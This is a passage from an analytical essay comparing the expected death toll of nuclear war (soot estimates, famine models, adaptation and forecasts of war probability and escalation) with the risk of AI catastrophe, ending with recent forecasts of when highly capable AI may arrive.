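Grilo took his figures from Metaculus. Forecasters there expected 21.5% of nuclear explosions before 2050 to be aimed at cities, which means about 450 city strikes in the 2,090-weapon war he considers. But under the question's rules, a strike did not count as aimed at a city if its main target was military or industrial, unless it hit a capital. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis points out that American planners count leaders, command centres and "war-sustaining" industries as legitimate military targets, and many of these are in cities. One of Grilo's critics added that a country would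 always do better to bomb its enemy's factories than its housing, and that bombing the factories would destroy the housing around them anyway. Far more than 450 weapons could therefore set cities on fire even if the forecast is right.

Michael Hinge, who has also modelled nuclear winter, thinks such forecasts understate the size of a war between great powers. In a comment on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, he argued that both sides would have strong reasons to fire their vulnerable weapons before losing them.

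Rodriguez's estimate has the opposite problem. She told Grilo that it covers any US–Russian war with at least one nuclear explosion, yet her 90% range starts at 2.7 billion deaths. That range gives almost no probability to a war that stops after a few dozen weapons. According to the Metaculus forecasts, most nuclear wars would involve no more than 100 explosions. A US–Russian war is more likely to escalate than most, but a limited one is surely less rare than her range implies.

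### The dispute over soot

Scientists have argued most about the smallest of the war scenarios, the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. Its 5 Tg of soot comes from Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues, whose published inputs multiply out as follows:

**100 fires × 13 km² each × 300,000 tonnes of fuel per km² × 1.6% turned into soot × 80% not rained out = 5 million tonnes**

In the calculation, each fire covers the same area as the Hiroshima firestorm and burns all the fuel in that area. The amount of fuel is midway between the team's figures for Indian and Pakistani cities.

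In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire instead of assuming its size. They modelled 40 minutes of burning in an area with about 13,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, less than a twentieth of the other team's figure. Scaled up to 100 fires, the simulation produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but only 0.2 Tg rose above 12 km, where they placed the bottom of the stratosphere. In their climate model, sunlight later lifted more of the soot, and about 0.8 Tg stayed up for years. When they started the same model with smoke at the heights the other team had assumed, 3.4 Tg stayed up. They concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

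Robock, Toon and colleagues replied in 2019 with three main objections:

- The simulated area held too little fuel for a firestorm, which needs around 40,000 tonnes per square kilometre.
- Forty minutes was too short, because the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and San Francisco burned for hours.
- The simulated air was dry. In real fires, moisture condenses into cloud and releases heat that lifts the smoke higher, as happened over Canada in 2017.

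The Los Alamos team then ran its model with more fuel. In the first 40 minutes, 0.5 Tg of soot rose above 12 km with 52,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, and 1.5 Tg with 726,000 tonnes. More fuel produced more soot, but the share that rose above 12 km stayed at 5–6%, so a firestorm did not lift smoke more efficiently. If sunlight then lifted extra soot in the same proportion as in the first study, the most intense fire would leave about 5 Tg in the stratosphere, the same as Toon and Robock's estimate.

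That agreement may be a coincidence. The largest fuel load is more than twice what Toon and Robock assume for Indian cities, and the Los Alamos researchers say their model turns fuel into soot at 10 to 100 times the realistic rate. Correcting for this would reduce the 5 Tg to between 0.05 and 0.5 Tg. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of a city would burn. The Los Alamos researchers argue that light materials burn within half an hour and use up the oxygen, while heavier ones smoulder without sending much smoke upwards. Their first simulation only partly supports stopping at 40 minutes, because the fires had produced 32% more soot by then than at 20 minutes.

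Later work supports Robock and Toon's point about moisture. Tarshish and Romps found in 2022 that plumes reached the stratosphere in moist air but fell well short of it in dry air. However, they did not model how much soot the resulting rain would wash out, and this washout could cancel part of the effect of moisture.

Other evidence suggests 5 Tg is too high. The fire in Nagasaki burned only a quarter of the area that the fire in Hiroshima did, although the two bombs had similar yields. If half the 100 fires resembled Nagasaki's, the total would fall to about 3 Tg. For larger weapons, Toon's team assumes the burned area grows in proportion to yield, so a 100-kiloton weapon would burn 87 km². A critic who writes as Bean argues the burned area grows more slowly, as blast damage does, which would make it 46 km². Grilo checked this against a simulator of nuclear effects and agreed with Toon's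 team.

The Second World War is the closest historical test. American air raids burned 461 km² of Japanese cities between February and August 1945, about a third of the area burned in the Indian–Pakistani scenario. Robock's team could not detect any cooling afterwards, but this result is inconclusive because the fires were spread over six months and the measurements were too poor to rule out a small effect.

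Ross thinks institutional interests help explain the dispute. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. The laboratories benefit from strategies that depend on being able to strike first, and those strategies make less sense if even a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it. Shulman has noted that military officials also doubted Carl Sagan's early research on nuclear winter, partly because he campaigned against nuclear weapons. Motives are a reason to check both teams' work, but outsiders cannot easily check Los Alamos's because its data and code are hard to obtain. The university studies are more open, but many rely on the same few climate simulations.

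### What the National Academies and the United Nations have added

The National Academies committee largely avoided judging between the two teams, although it examined classified modelling of the smoke as well as published research. It ran no models and did not estimate the cooling, lost harvests or deaths for any of its four scenarios, which involve 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Fallout was outside its remit.

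The committee did identify where the estimates are weakest. It considered climate models relatively reliable, but found much less knowledge about the steps before and after them:

- **Fires:** Nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities contain. Old urban fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and a blast can put out flames or leave rubble that smoulders.
- **Smoke:** Models struggle to predict how high it would rise. How much soot rain would remove remains a major unknown.
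- **Climate:** Estimates of how the oceans would respond depend on a single model.
- **Food and society:** Most research on crops and ecosystems concerns gradual warming instead of sudden cooling, and human behaviour is hard to predict.

Errors at each step carry over into the next, so the uncertainty is greatest for deaths. The National Academies concluded that too little is known to give precise figures for the consequences of a particular war. That is a reason to distrust confident estimates, whether low or high. The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. By February 2026, no such project existed for nuclear winter.

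The United Nations has started its first study of the subject since 1988. A panel of 21 scientists will examine effects on climate, farming, health and the economy over periods from days to decades, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel first met in September 2025, and in May 2026 UNODA (2026) said it expected the final report in 2027. The panel's mandate includes identifying gaps in the research, so it may not produce a death toll either.

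Some recent research points to harms that the famine models omit. In 2026, Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues found that the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Also, nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, are now growing plants under such light to find out how they respond.

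### How many deaths adaptation could prevent

Even if the soot estimates are right, people might do more to save themselves than Xia and colleagues assume in their main case. The table compares several such measures with that case, using the original study's population of 6.7 billion.

| Measure | Famine deaths averted | Cooperation it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Countries keep trading food in the 2010 pattern | 160 million at 47 Tg, 20 million at 150 Tg | Exporters go on selling food while their own people go hungry |
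| Households eat all the food they now waste | 260 million at 150 Tg | Rationing within each country |
| People also eat all the grain now fed to animals, and the world pools its food | All 2.5 billion at 47 Tg, about 2.4 billion at 150 Tg | Worldwide rationing |
| Countries keep trading and quickly expand resilient foods | Potentially all, even in a severe nuclear winter | Trade, aid and rapid industrial conversion across borders |

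Grilo interpolated between the study's scenarios and calculated that, with worldwide rationing, food would run short only above about 84 Tg of soot. At 150 Tg, the pooled food would provide 1,080 kilocalories per person per day, enough to feed 57% of people at the study's minimum of 1,911.

Some people can live on less than that minimum. Official figures put the food supply of the Central African Republic at about 1,730 kilocalories per person a day in 2015, and protein-energy malnutrition killed about 0.03% of its population that year. A reviewer of Grilo's work objected that such figures miss smuggled food, so people there probably ate more. The comparison is weak evidence about the exact threshold, but it is a reason to doubt that everyone who gets less than 1,911 kilocalories a day would die.

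Resilient foods are foods that people could produce despite cold and darkness, including seaweed, crops in simple greenhouses, and protein from bacteria grown on natural gas. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* is the main study behind the last row of the table. It shows what is physically possible if governments act fast and work together, but does not estimate how likely that is. Blouin and colleagues found in 2025 that farmers could also substantially reduce the loss of yields by moving crops to places where the new climate suited them, but the number of lives this saved would depend on who received the food.

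In a 2016 paper, ALLFED's David Denkenberger and a colleague estimated a 0.1–1% chance that resilient foods would feed everyone who would otherwise starve, given existing preparation. They raised this to 1–10% if governments had a plan, and to 7–70% if governments had also done research and development. In a famine that would otherwise kill 2.1 billion people, the averages of these ranges imply about 8 million, 80 million and 550 million lives saved. The ranges are guesses, and Grilo, who has worked for ALLFED as a contractor, suspects they are far too optimistic.

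Cooperation could also fail badly. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments restricted exports to protect their own supplies, and a nuclear war would put them under far greater pressure. Moersdorf and colleagues calculated in 2024 that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other farm supplies could cut production by up to 70%, and part of this loss would add to the losses from cold. The baseline famine totals leave out the effects of losing these supplies, so they are not a worst case.

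### Grilo's estimate, input by input

Grilo multiplies several inputs to estimate that a large nuclear war would cause 392 million famine deaths. He then multiplies that by his probability of such a war to get 12.9 million expected famine deaths before 2050, or about 500,000 a year.

| Input | Grilo's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large war before 2050 | 3.3% | Metaculus forecasts of any nuclear use and of escalation |
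| Weapons exploded in such a war | 2,090 | About 22% of the warheads expected to exist in 2037 |
| Share aimed at cities | 21.5% | Metaculus forecast |
| Yield of each | 189 kilotons | Average of the US arsenal |
| Soot per kiloton | 260 tonnes | Midpoint between Los Alamos and Toon on a logarithmic scale |
| Share of people who starve | 4.4% | Xia and colleagues' model with extensive adaptation |
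| World population | 8.86 billion | Forecast for 2037 |

Grilo's figures for weapons, yields and soot per kiloton combine to give 22 Tg of soot. This is less than Rodriguez's average of 31 Tg, but the difference is too small to explain why Grilo's toll is so much lower. The main case of Xia and colleagues, applied to the same 22 Tg, leaves 18% of people without food, four times Grilo's share.

He lowers the estimate from 18% to 4.4% by assuming that people eat all the grain meant for animals, waste nothing and keep trading. He also expects the soot to clear faster, falling to 37% of its starting amount in 4.7 years instead of 8.6, but this matters little in the first two years. He assumes that the change in climate from less than about 11 Tg of soot would starve nobody. He considers these assumptions fair when taken together because the original study leaves out foreign aid, new crop varieties,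 resilient foods and economic growth since 2010.

Denkenberger thought the package was too optimistic. He argued that cold and hunger in countries far from the war would also disrupt trade, so Grilo should not attribute that disruption mainly to bombed ports and factories. Grilo calculated that a complete loss of food trade would raise his estimate of the share of people who die from 4.4% to 9.4%. Denkenberger also objected to the 11 Tg threshold, since people die of hunger even now and any loss of food would kill more. Grilo's own check suggested that starting the deaths at zero soot would nearly double the toll, although he preferred a curve that stays almost flat at first. With shortages of fuel and fertiliser, conflict and unrest, Denkenberger thought the share could be 25%, or about 2.1 billion people at today's population.

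The figure for soot per kiloton is harder to defend. Grilo derived 32 tonnes from the Los Alamos work and 2,150 from Toon's, a 68-fold difference. The two teams' published results for the India–Pakistan war, 0.8 and 5 Tg, are much closer. He lowered the Los Alamos figure to correct for its excess soot and raised Toon's because he thinks the targeted cities contain more fuel. He then took the geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product.

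Expected deaths require an average weighted by probability, although a geometric mean is a reasonable guess at the middle of such a wide range. By Grilo's scaling, the toll would be about 47 million if Los Alamos is right and 3.2 billion if Toon is. If each has an even chance of being right, the expected toll is 1.6 billion, four times Grilo's figure. If the high case instead came from the 500-weapon scenario of Xia and colleagues, at 940 tonnes per kiloton, the expected toll would still be about 730 million.

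Grilo recognised the problem and calculated that treating the two figures as the ends of a 90% range would raise the average soot 2.3 times. He rejected this approach because very wide distributions can produce absurdly high averages. That concern is fair for open-ended distributions, but it doesn't apply when two specific estimates are given equal weight, because the soot can never exceed the higher one. In his 2024 post on extinction, however, he used a wide distribution with an average of 2,420 tonnes per kiloton, nine times his earlier figure.

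His total also covers only famine caused by the change in climate and leaves out famine caused by wrecked infrastructure. He guesses that the explosions would kill another 337 million people directly, which brings the deaths in his large war to about 730 million.

### Death tolls from lowest to highest

Shulman's view falls between Grilo's and Rodriguez's. He thinks a war would probably involve fewer warheads, less soot and a smaller famine than Rodriguez assumed, but he still expects casualties in the billions. Combining Rodriguez's soot estimate with the famine model of Xia and colleagues gives a similar figure of 2.1 billion. That figure is a more plausible central estimate than 392 million or 5.5 billion because it doesn't require near-complete adaptation or an attack on hundreds of cities in every war.

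In the twenty-year worked example, each billion deaths from nuclear war adds about 0.9 percentage points to the break-even probability for AI. This holds only if the death toll is an average over nuclear exchanges of every size. The table shows how many people would die of famine if the war happened. It applies the percentage of people killed in each estimate to today's population of 8.3 billion, except for Rodriguez's figure, which is her own.

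| Famine deaths | Estimate | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially none | Severe nuclear winter with resilient foods | Governments keep trading and convert industry to food production in time |
| Up to 44 million | Grilo's large war with Los Alamos soot | Cities burn briefly and little smoke reaches the stratosphere |
| 370 million | Grilo's main estimate | Soot is midway between the two teams on a logarithmic scale, and people adapt well |
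| 0.7–1.5 billion | Grilo's war with even odds on low and high soot | Either team could be right, and people adapt well |
| 1.5 billion | Grilo's 22 Tg with Xia and colleagues' famine | Food trade stops and people adapt little |
| 2.1 billion | Denkenberger's 25% death share at about 22 Tg | Trade in fuel and fertiliser also breaks down |
| 2.1 billion | Rodriguez's 31 Tg with Xia and colleagues' famine | Some wars spread to cities, and food trade stops |
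| 3.6 billion | 150 Tg with worldwide rationing | Thousands of weapons hit cities, but the world pools its food |
| 5.5 billion | Rodriguez's own estimate | A hand-drawn curve links soot to deaths |
| 6.6 billion | 150 Tg in Xia and colleagues' main case | Thousands of weapons hit cities, and food trade stops |

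## The yearly chance of a large nuclear war

Published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war range from 0.01% to more than 2%, partly because forecasters use the term for anything from a single explosion to attacks on hundreds of cities. Only a war close to the largest of these would kill 2.1 billion people, so calculating expected deaths from that toll requires multiplying it by the probability of a war that large.

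### Any use of nuclear weapons

The crudest method is to divide the number of wars in which nuclear weapons have been used by the number of years they have existed. When Rethink Priorities published its estimate in 2019, that was one war in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. But in 1945 only the United States had the bomb, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

Experts usually estimate nuclear risk over several years. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists in security and non-proliferation, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 2.2% a year, because a 97.8% chance of avoiding an attack each year gives an 80% chance of avoiding one for ten years. No attack occurred in those ten years, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, since it implied an 80% chance of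 that outcome.

Other groups gave lower figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites 11 nuclear experts who in 1997 gave a 29% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, or 0.7% a year. In 2018, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a state would kill anyone with a nuclear weapon before 2021, or about 0.4% a year.

### An exchange between the United States and Russia

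Luisa Rodriguez's estimate for Rethink Priorities, 0.38% a year, is a simple average of three figures:

- 0.9% for a US–Russian war that starts by mistake, from a 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler
- 0.24% for an exchange between NATO and Russia, from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts
- 0.01% for a nuclear attack that kills someone in Russia, from the superforecasters of 2018

The 2013 model supplies 78% of the sum of the three figures that Rodriguez averages. It uses a count of near misses and assumes that each could have ended in war. In one near miss, in 1960, an American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty when it had only detected the moon rising. Officers worked out the mistake after no other system raised an alarm. Cases like this could mean that the world has been lucky or that the checks work. The model's 90% range runs from 0.02%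 to 7%. Without this model, Rodriguez's average would be 0.13%. The geometric mean of all three figures, which gives the largest one less influence, is also 0.13%.

Rodriguez found several apparent typing errors in the published report of the 2015 survey, and it is unclear whether the experts were looking 20 or 25 years ahead. She was right to call her own results "deceptively precise". Williams and colleagues cite the same survey for the chance of a different event, a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. They give it as 5% over 25 years (0.2% a year) in one place and 6.8% by 2030 (about 0.45% a year) in another.

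Estimates were higher after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The next month Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, put the chance of a deadly nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia at 0.8% over a year. In a critique written with the forecasting researcher Rosenberg, the nuclear-policy specialist Scoblic gave a 5% chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, for a combined chance of 1.25%. Even without the invasion, he would have raised Rodriguez's 0.38% to 0.65%, because most US–Russian arms control treaties had collapsed and both countries were developing low-yield weapons that leaders might find easier to use.

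### A war that kills at least 10 million people

Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. They asked 110 experts, most with at least five years of relevant work, and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Participants answered questions about the causes of nuclear war in spring 2024 and about policies that summer, typically spending nine hours in total. Separately, 401 members of the public completed a shorter version.

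| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% |

The experts disagreed with one another even more than with the superforecasters. The middle half of their answers runs from 0.05% to 1% a year. The median also doesn't reflect how high the top answers are, which matters for expected deaths. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more over the whole forecast period, so their average for that period must be at least 6% and is probably well above that.

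Neither group's track record shows whose forecasts are more reliable here. Superforecasters have beaten experts at predicting political events, but mostly over periods of one to six months. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on major cities. Those with high forecasts cited current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control.

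Participants divided the risk fairly evenly among five pairs of adversaries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two sides on the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Russia and NATO had a slightly larger share than the others, roughly a quarter. Williams and colleagues also asked how likely certain events were by 2030, and how much each would change the forecast for 2045.

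| Event by 2030 | Chance, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Risk multiplied by, experts | Risk multiplied by, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear explosion, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 in a year | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
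| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills 500 in a year | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1 |

The experts thought an invasion of Taiwan would raise the risk of catastrophe less than a war between Russia and the United States would, but that an invasion was five times as likely. Their median answers were a 25% chance of an invasion and an 11.5% risk of catastrophe if one happens. Multiplying these gives 2.9 percentage points, more than half of the total 5% risk. A war between Russia and the United States contributes only 0.8 points. These contributions are rough estimates, because medians from different people do not combine exactly and only 36 experts answered the Taiwan question.

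Participants also judged six policies. The most popular was a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis, which experts thought would cut the risk by 25% and superforecasters by 15%. The second most popular was for each nuclear state to review how it might launch weapons by mistake, which experts thought would cut the risk by 20% and superforecasters by 10%. Experts thought a joint framework for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses, would cut the risk by 20%, while superforecasters put the cut at 7%.

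Experts expected that a complete ban on nuclear tests, a ban on making material for bombs, and an end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch would each reduce the risk by about 10%. Some participants thought ending sole authority would increase the risk by slowing the American response. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract of the article based on the survey, also lists no-first-use pledges among the widely discussed ideas that participants considered less important.

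The experts think all six policies together would halve the risk, and the superforecasters think they would cut it by 42%. Halving the experts' rate would bring it to 0.12% a year, still more than twice the rate the superforecasters expect with no new policies.

### Full-scale war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated the chance of full-scale war from crises like that of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. His course handout, Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation in four steps:

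1. Between 1960 and 2010, three events could have set off a major crisis over Cuba: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba in the 1980s, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is 6% a year.
2. One of the three led to such a crisis, which gives 2% a year.
3. Hellman gave a crisis of this kind a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, or 0.2–1% a year.
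4. He gave that first use a 10–50% chance of growing into full-scale war, or 0.02–0.5% a year.

Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. But it could be too high if he overestimated the chance of escalation, which he had to judge without data. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the White House did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. Using Bundy's 1% as the chance of first use would lower the bottom of Hellman's range to 0.002% a year.

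Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, gave a higher estimate of about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. He ruled out 10% because the chance of surviving 60 years of mutual deterrence would then have been less than 1 in 500. He also rejected 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. But the chance of 60 years without a war is 94% at a yearly rate of 0.1% and 55% at 1%, so the record slightly favours the lower rate.

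Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the forecasts of 13 people with excellent records on the site. On 24 March 2022, their median chance of a full-scale US–Russian exchange before the end of the year was 0.35%. Over about nine months, that corresponds to roughly 0.45% a year. The forecasts were made during a war in which Russia had just raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. The forecasters considered a mistake or false alarm more likely to start the exchange than deliberate escalation. They counted an exchange as "full-scale" if each side launched at least 100 warheads, whereas each side launches more than 1,000 in Rodriguez's scenario.

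Other estimates that year were much higher. The journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré reported that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent major US–Russian nuclear war at one in six. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the danger to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. With a six-chambered gun, the yearly chance rises from 1.2% to 17%. Even at 17% a year, there would be a 48% chance of getting through four years without a nuclear war, so the absence of one since then is only weak evidence against Hellman's estimate. But a rate for the worst months of a crisis is a poor guide to the risk over the next twenty years.

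### Warnings since the 2024 survey

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its end could affect the size of a war as well as the chance of one, since both countries can put more warheads on missiles they already have.

In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Its director, Karim Haggag, nevertheless told the news agency AFP that nuclear risks were rising (*World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*). His reasons included the breakdown of arms control, competition between nuclear powers, and the movement of weapons out of storage.

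Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points to two recent crises. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces threatened Crimea. In 2025, India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states and struck each other with missiles and drones. Bunn uses a yearly chance of one in a thousand only to illustrate how a small risk adds up over time.

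In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* put nuclear war and malicious use of AI at the top of a list of 17 threats to health this century, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). This ranking cannot be converted into a yearly chance of nuclear war.

The 2026 warnings all suggest a higher risk, but they are not new probability forecasts. Scoblic raised Rodriguez's estimate from 0.38% to 0.65%, which suggests that failing treaties might increase the risk by a factor of 1.7. Applying that factor to the 2024 survey would partly double-count the danger, because the experts were already worried about arms control and some evaluated a successor to New START. Even the full 1.7-fold increase is much smaller than the fivefold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

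### How often a first use would become a full-scale war

Suppose that someone uses nuclear weapons in 1% of years. One use in ten grows into a full-scale war that kills 2.1 billion people, and the others kill a million people on average. Expected deaths are then:

**1% × (10% × 2.1 billion + 90% × 1 million) = 2.1 million a year**

Nearly all the expected deaths come from the one case in ten that escalates, so the estimate depends heavily on the chance of escalation. Multiplying 1% by 2.1 billion deaths would ignore that chance and give 21 million, ten times too many. Using the million deaths of a typical case instead would give 10,000, about 200 times too few.

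Samotsvety put the chance that London would be hit if NATO and Russia exchanged nuclear fire at 18%, while Scoblic put it at 65%. Scoblic cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that a yearly exercise always ended in global nuclear war. An exercise designed to train nuclear forces may not show whether leaders would stop short of that in a real conflict. The table compares these figures with others, including some from a 2008 survey of experts on global risks that Rodriguez also consulted.

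| If this happens | Chance that it becomes this | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia | Nuclear attack on London | 18% (Samotsvety), 65% (Scoblic and Rosenberg) |
| First nuclear use in a US–Russian crisis over Cuba | Full-scale war | 10–50% (Hellman) |
| Russian nuclear weapon kills someone abroad in 2022 | Full-scale US–Russian exchange | About 18% (Metaculus) |
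| Deliberate nuclear explosion by 2030 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 20% for experts, 7% for superforecasters (Williams and colleagues) |
| Nuclear war kills at least a million people | At least a billion deaths | About 30% (2008 survey, from Rethink Priorities) |

The Metaculus figure is the ratio of two median forecasts, 0.35% and 2%. Each figure from Williams and colleagues is a group's median forecast multiplied by the increase that group expected after a deliberate explosion. Most estimates of the chance of escalation are below 50%, but none is so low that escalation would be a remote possibility.

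The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) shows how much experts disagree about the steps of escalation. In three workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and forecasters considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would move through five further stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

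Participants' estimates of the chance that one of the crises with China would reach the final stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude, and their fields of expertise did not explain the differences. Disagreements about each step multiply over the chain. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets a final chance of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion.

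Participants agreed more about what would follow a first use. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's use in the region and least likely to reach a US state. That supports the view that most uses would stay limited, but the workshop counted any nuclear explosion outside the country's own territory as a use, even a test over the sea. Participants generally expected a test or demonstration to come first, and leaders would find it much easier to stop after a test than after an attack on a city. The workshop estimates also assume that a crisis has already begun, so turning them into yearly rates would require knowing how often such crises occur.

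### Low, middle and high rates

A reasonable low estimate for the chance of full-scale war between the United States and Russia is 0.01% a year. Superforecasters in the 2024 survey put the yearly chance of any nuclear war that kills 10 million people at 0.05%, and attributed about a quarter of that risk to Russia and NATO.

Several estimates point to a middle rate of about 0.1% a year. A quarter of the experts' 0.24% is 0.06%. Rodriguez's 0.38% would imply 0.07–0.25% if between 18% and 65% of US–Russian exchanges became full-scale wars. Toby Ord's 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year, and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave about 0.1% for a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

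The high rate is 0.5%, the top of Hellman's range for Cuban crises and close to the Metaculus forecast for 2022. Using it means assuming the danger stays near its 2022 level. Hellman's later figure of 1% is possible, but his argument does not rule out a lower rate.

The next table combines these rates with a toll of 2.1 billion deaths, which comes from Rodriguez's soot estimate and the famine model of Xia and colleagues. The soot estimate assumes about 2,400 weapons, so the toll is a better estimate for a full-scale war than for an average over exchanges of every size. The break-even probability assumes an AI catastrophe kills everyone, and the figures ignore natural deaths.

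| Rate | Yearly chance of full-scale war | Chance over 20 years | Expected deaths over 20 years | Break-even probability for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4 million | 0.05% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 2% | 42 million | 0.5% |
| High | 0.5% | 9.5% | 200 million | 2.4% |

Even the high rate gives only half as many expected deaths as the original worked example, which got 400 million by combining Rodriguez's 0.38% with 5.5 billion deaths. If a full-scale war put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere and killed 6.6 billion people, the expected deaths and break-even probabilities in the table would be about three times as high.

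The risk of other nuclear wars adds to these totals. Experts in the 2024 survey typically attributed 15% of the risk of a war that kills 10 million people to a war between India and Pakistan, which is a chance of about 0.04% a year. If such a war starved a billion people to death, the risk of it would add about 360,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2.1 million from a US–Russian war at the middle rate.

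## The chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming decades and how many it would kill

Estimates of nuclear risk can draw on eighty years of crises and near misses. AI has no comparable record, so forecasters have to combine several judgements instead:

**Expected deaths = chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe × death share × number of people alive**

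Disagreements about when capable AI will arrive and what fraction of people a catastrophe would kill typically change the estimate of expected deaths by a factor of two or three. The estimate can change by a factor of more than a hundred depending on whether one thinks capable AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

### When AI capable of causing a catastrophe might arrive

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top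 human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the forecaster who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then extrapolated several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate, and most of the results fell in 2027 or 2028.

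Several of these extrapolations use data about the same company, so they are not fully independent. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that other experts also now expect superintelligent AI much sooner. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. A more cautious forecast, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gives slightly under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

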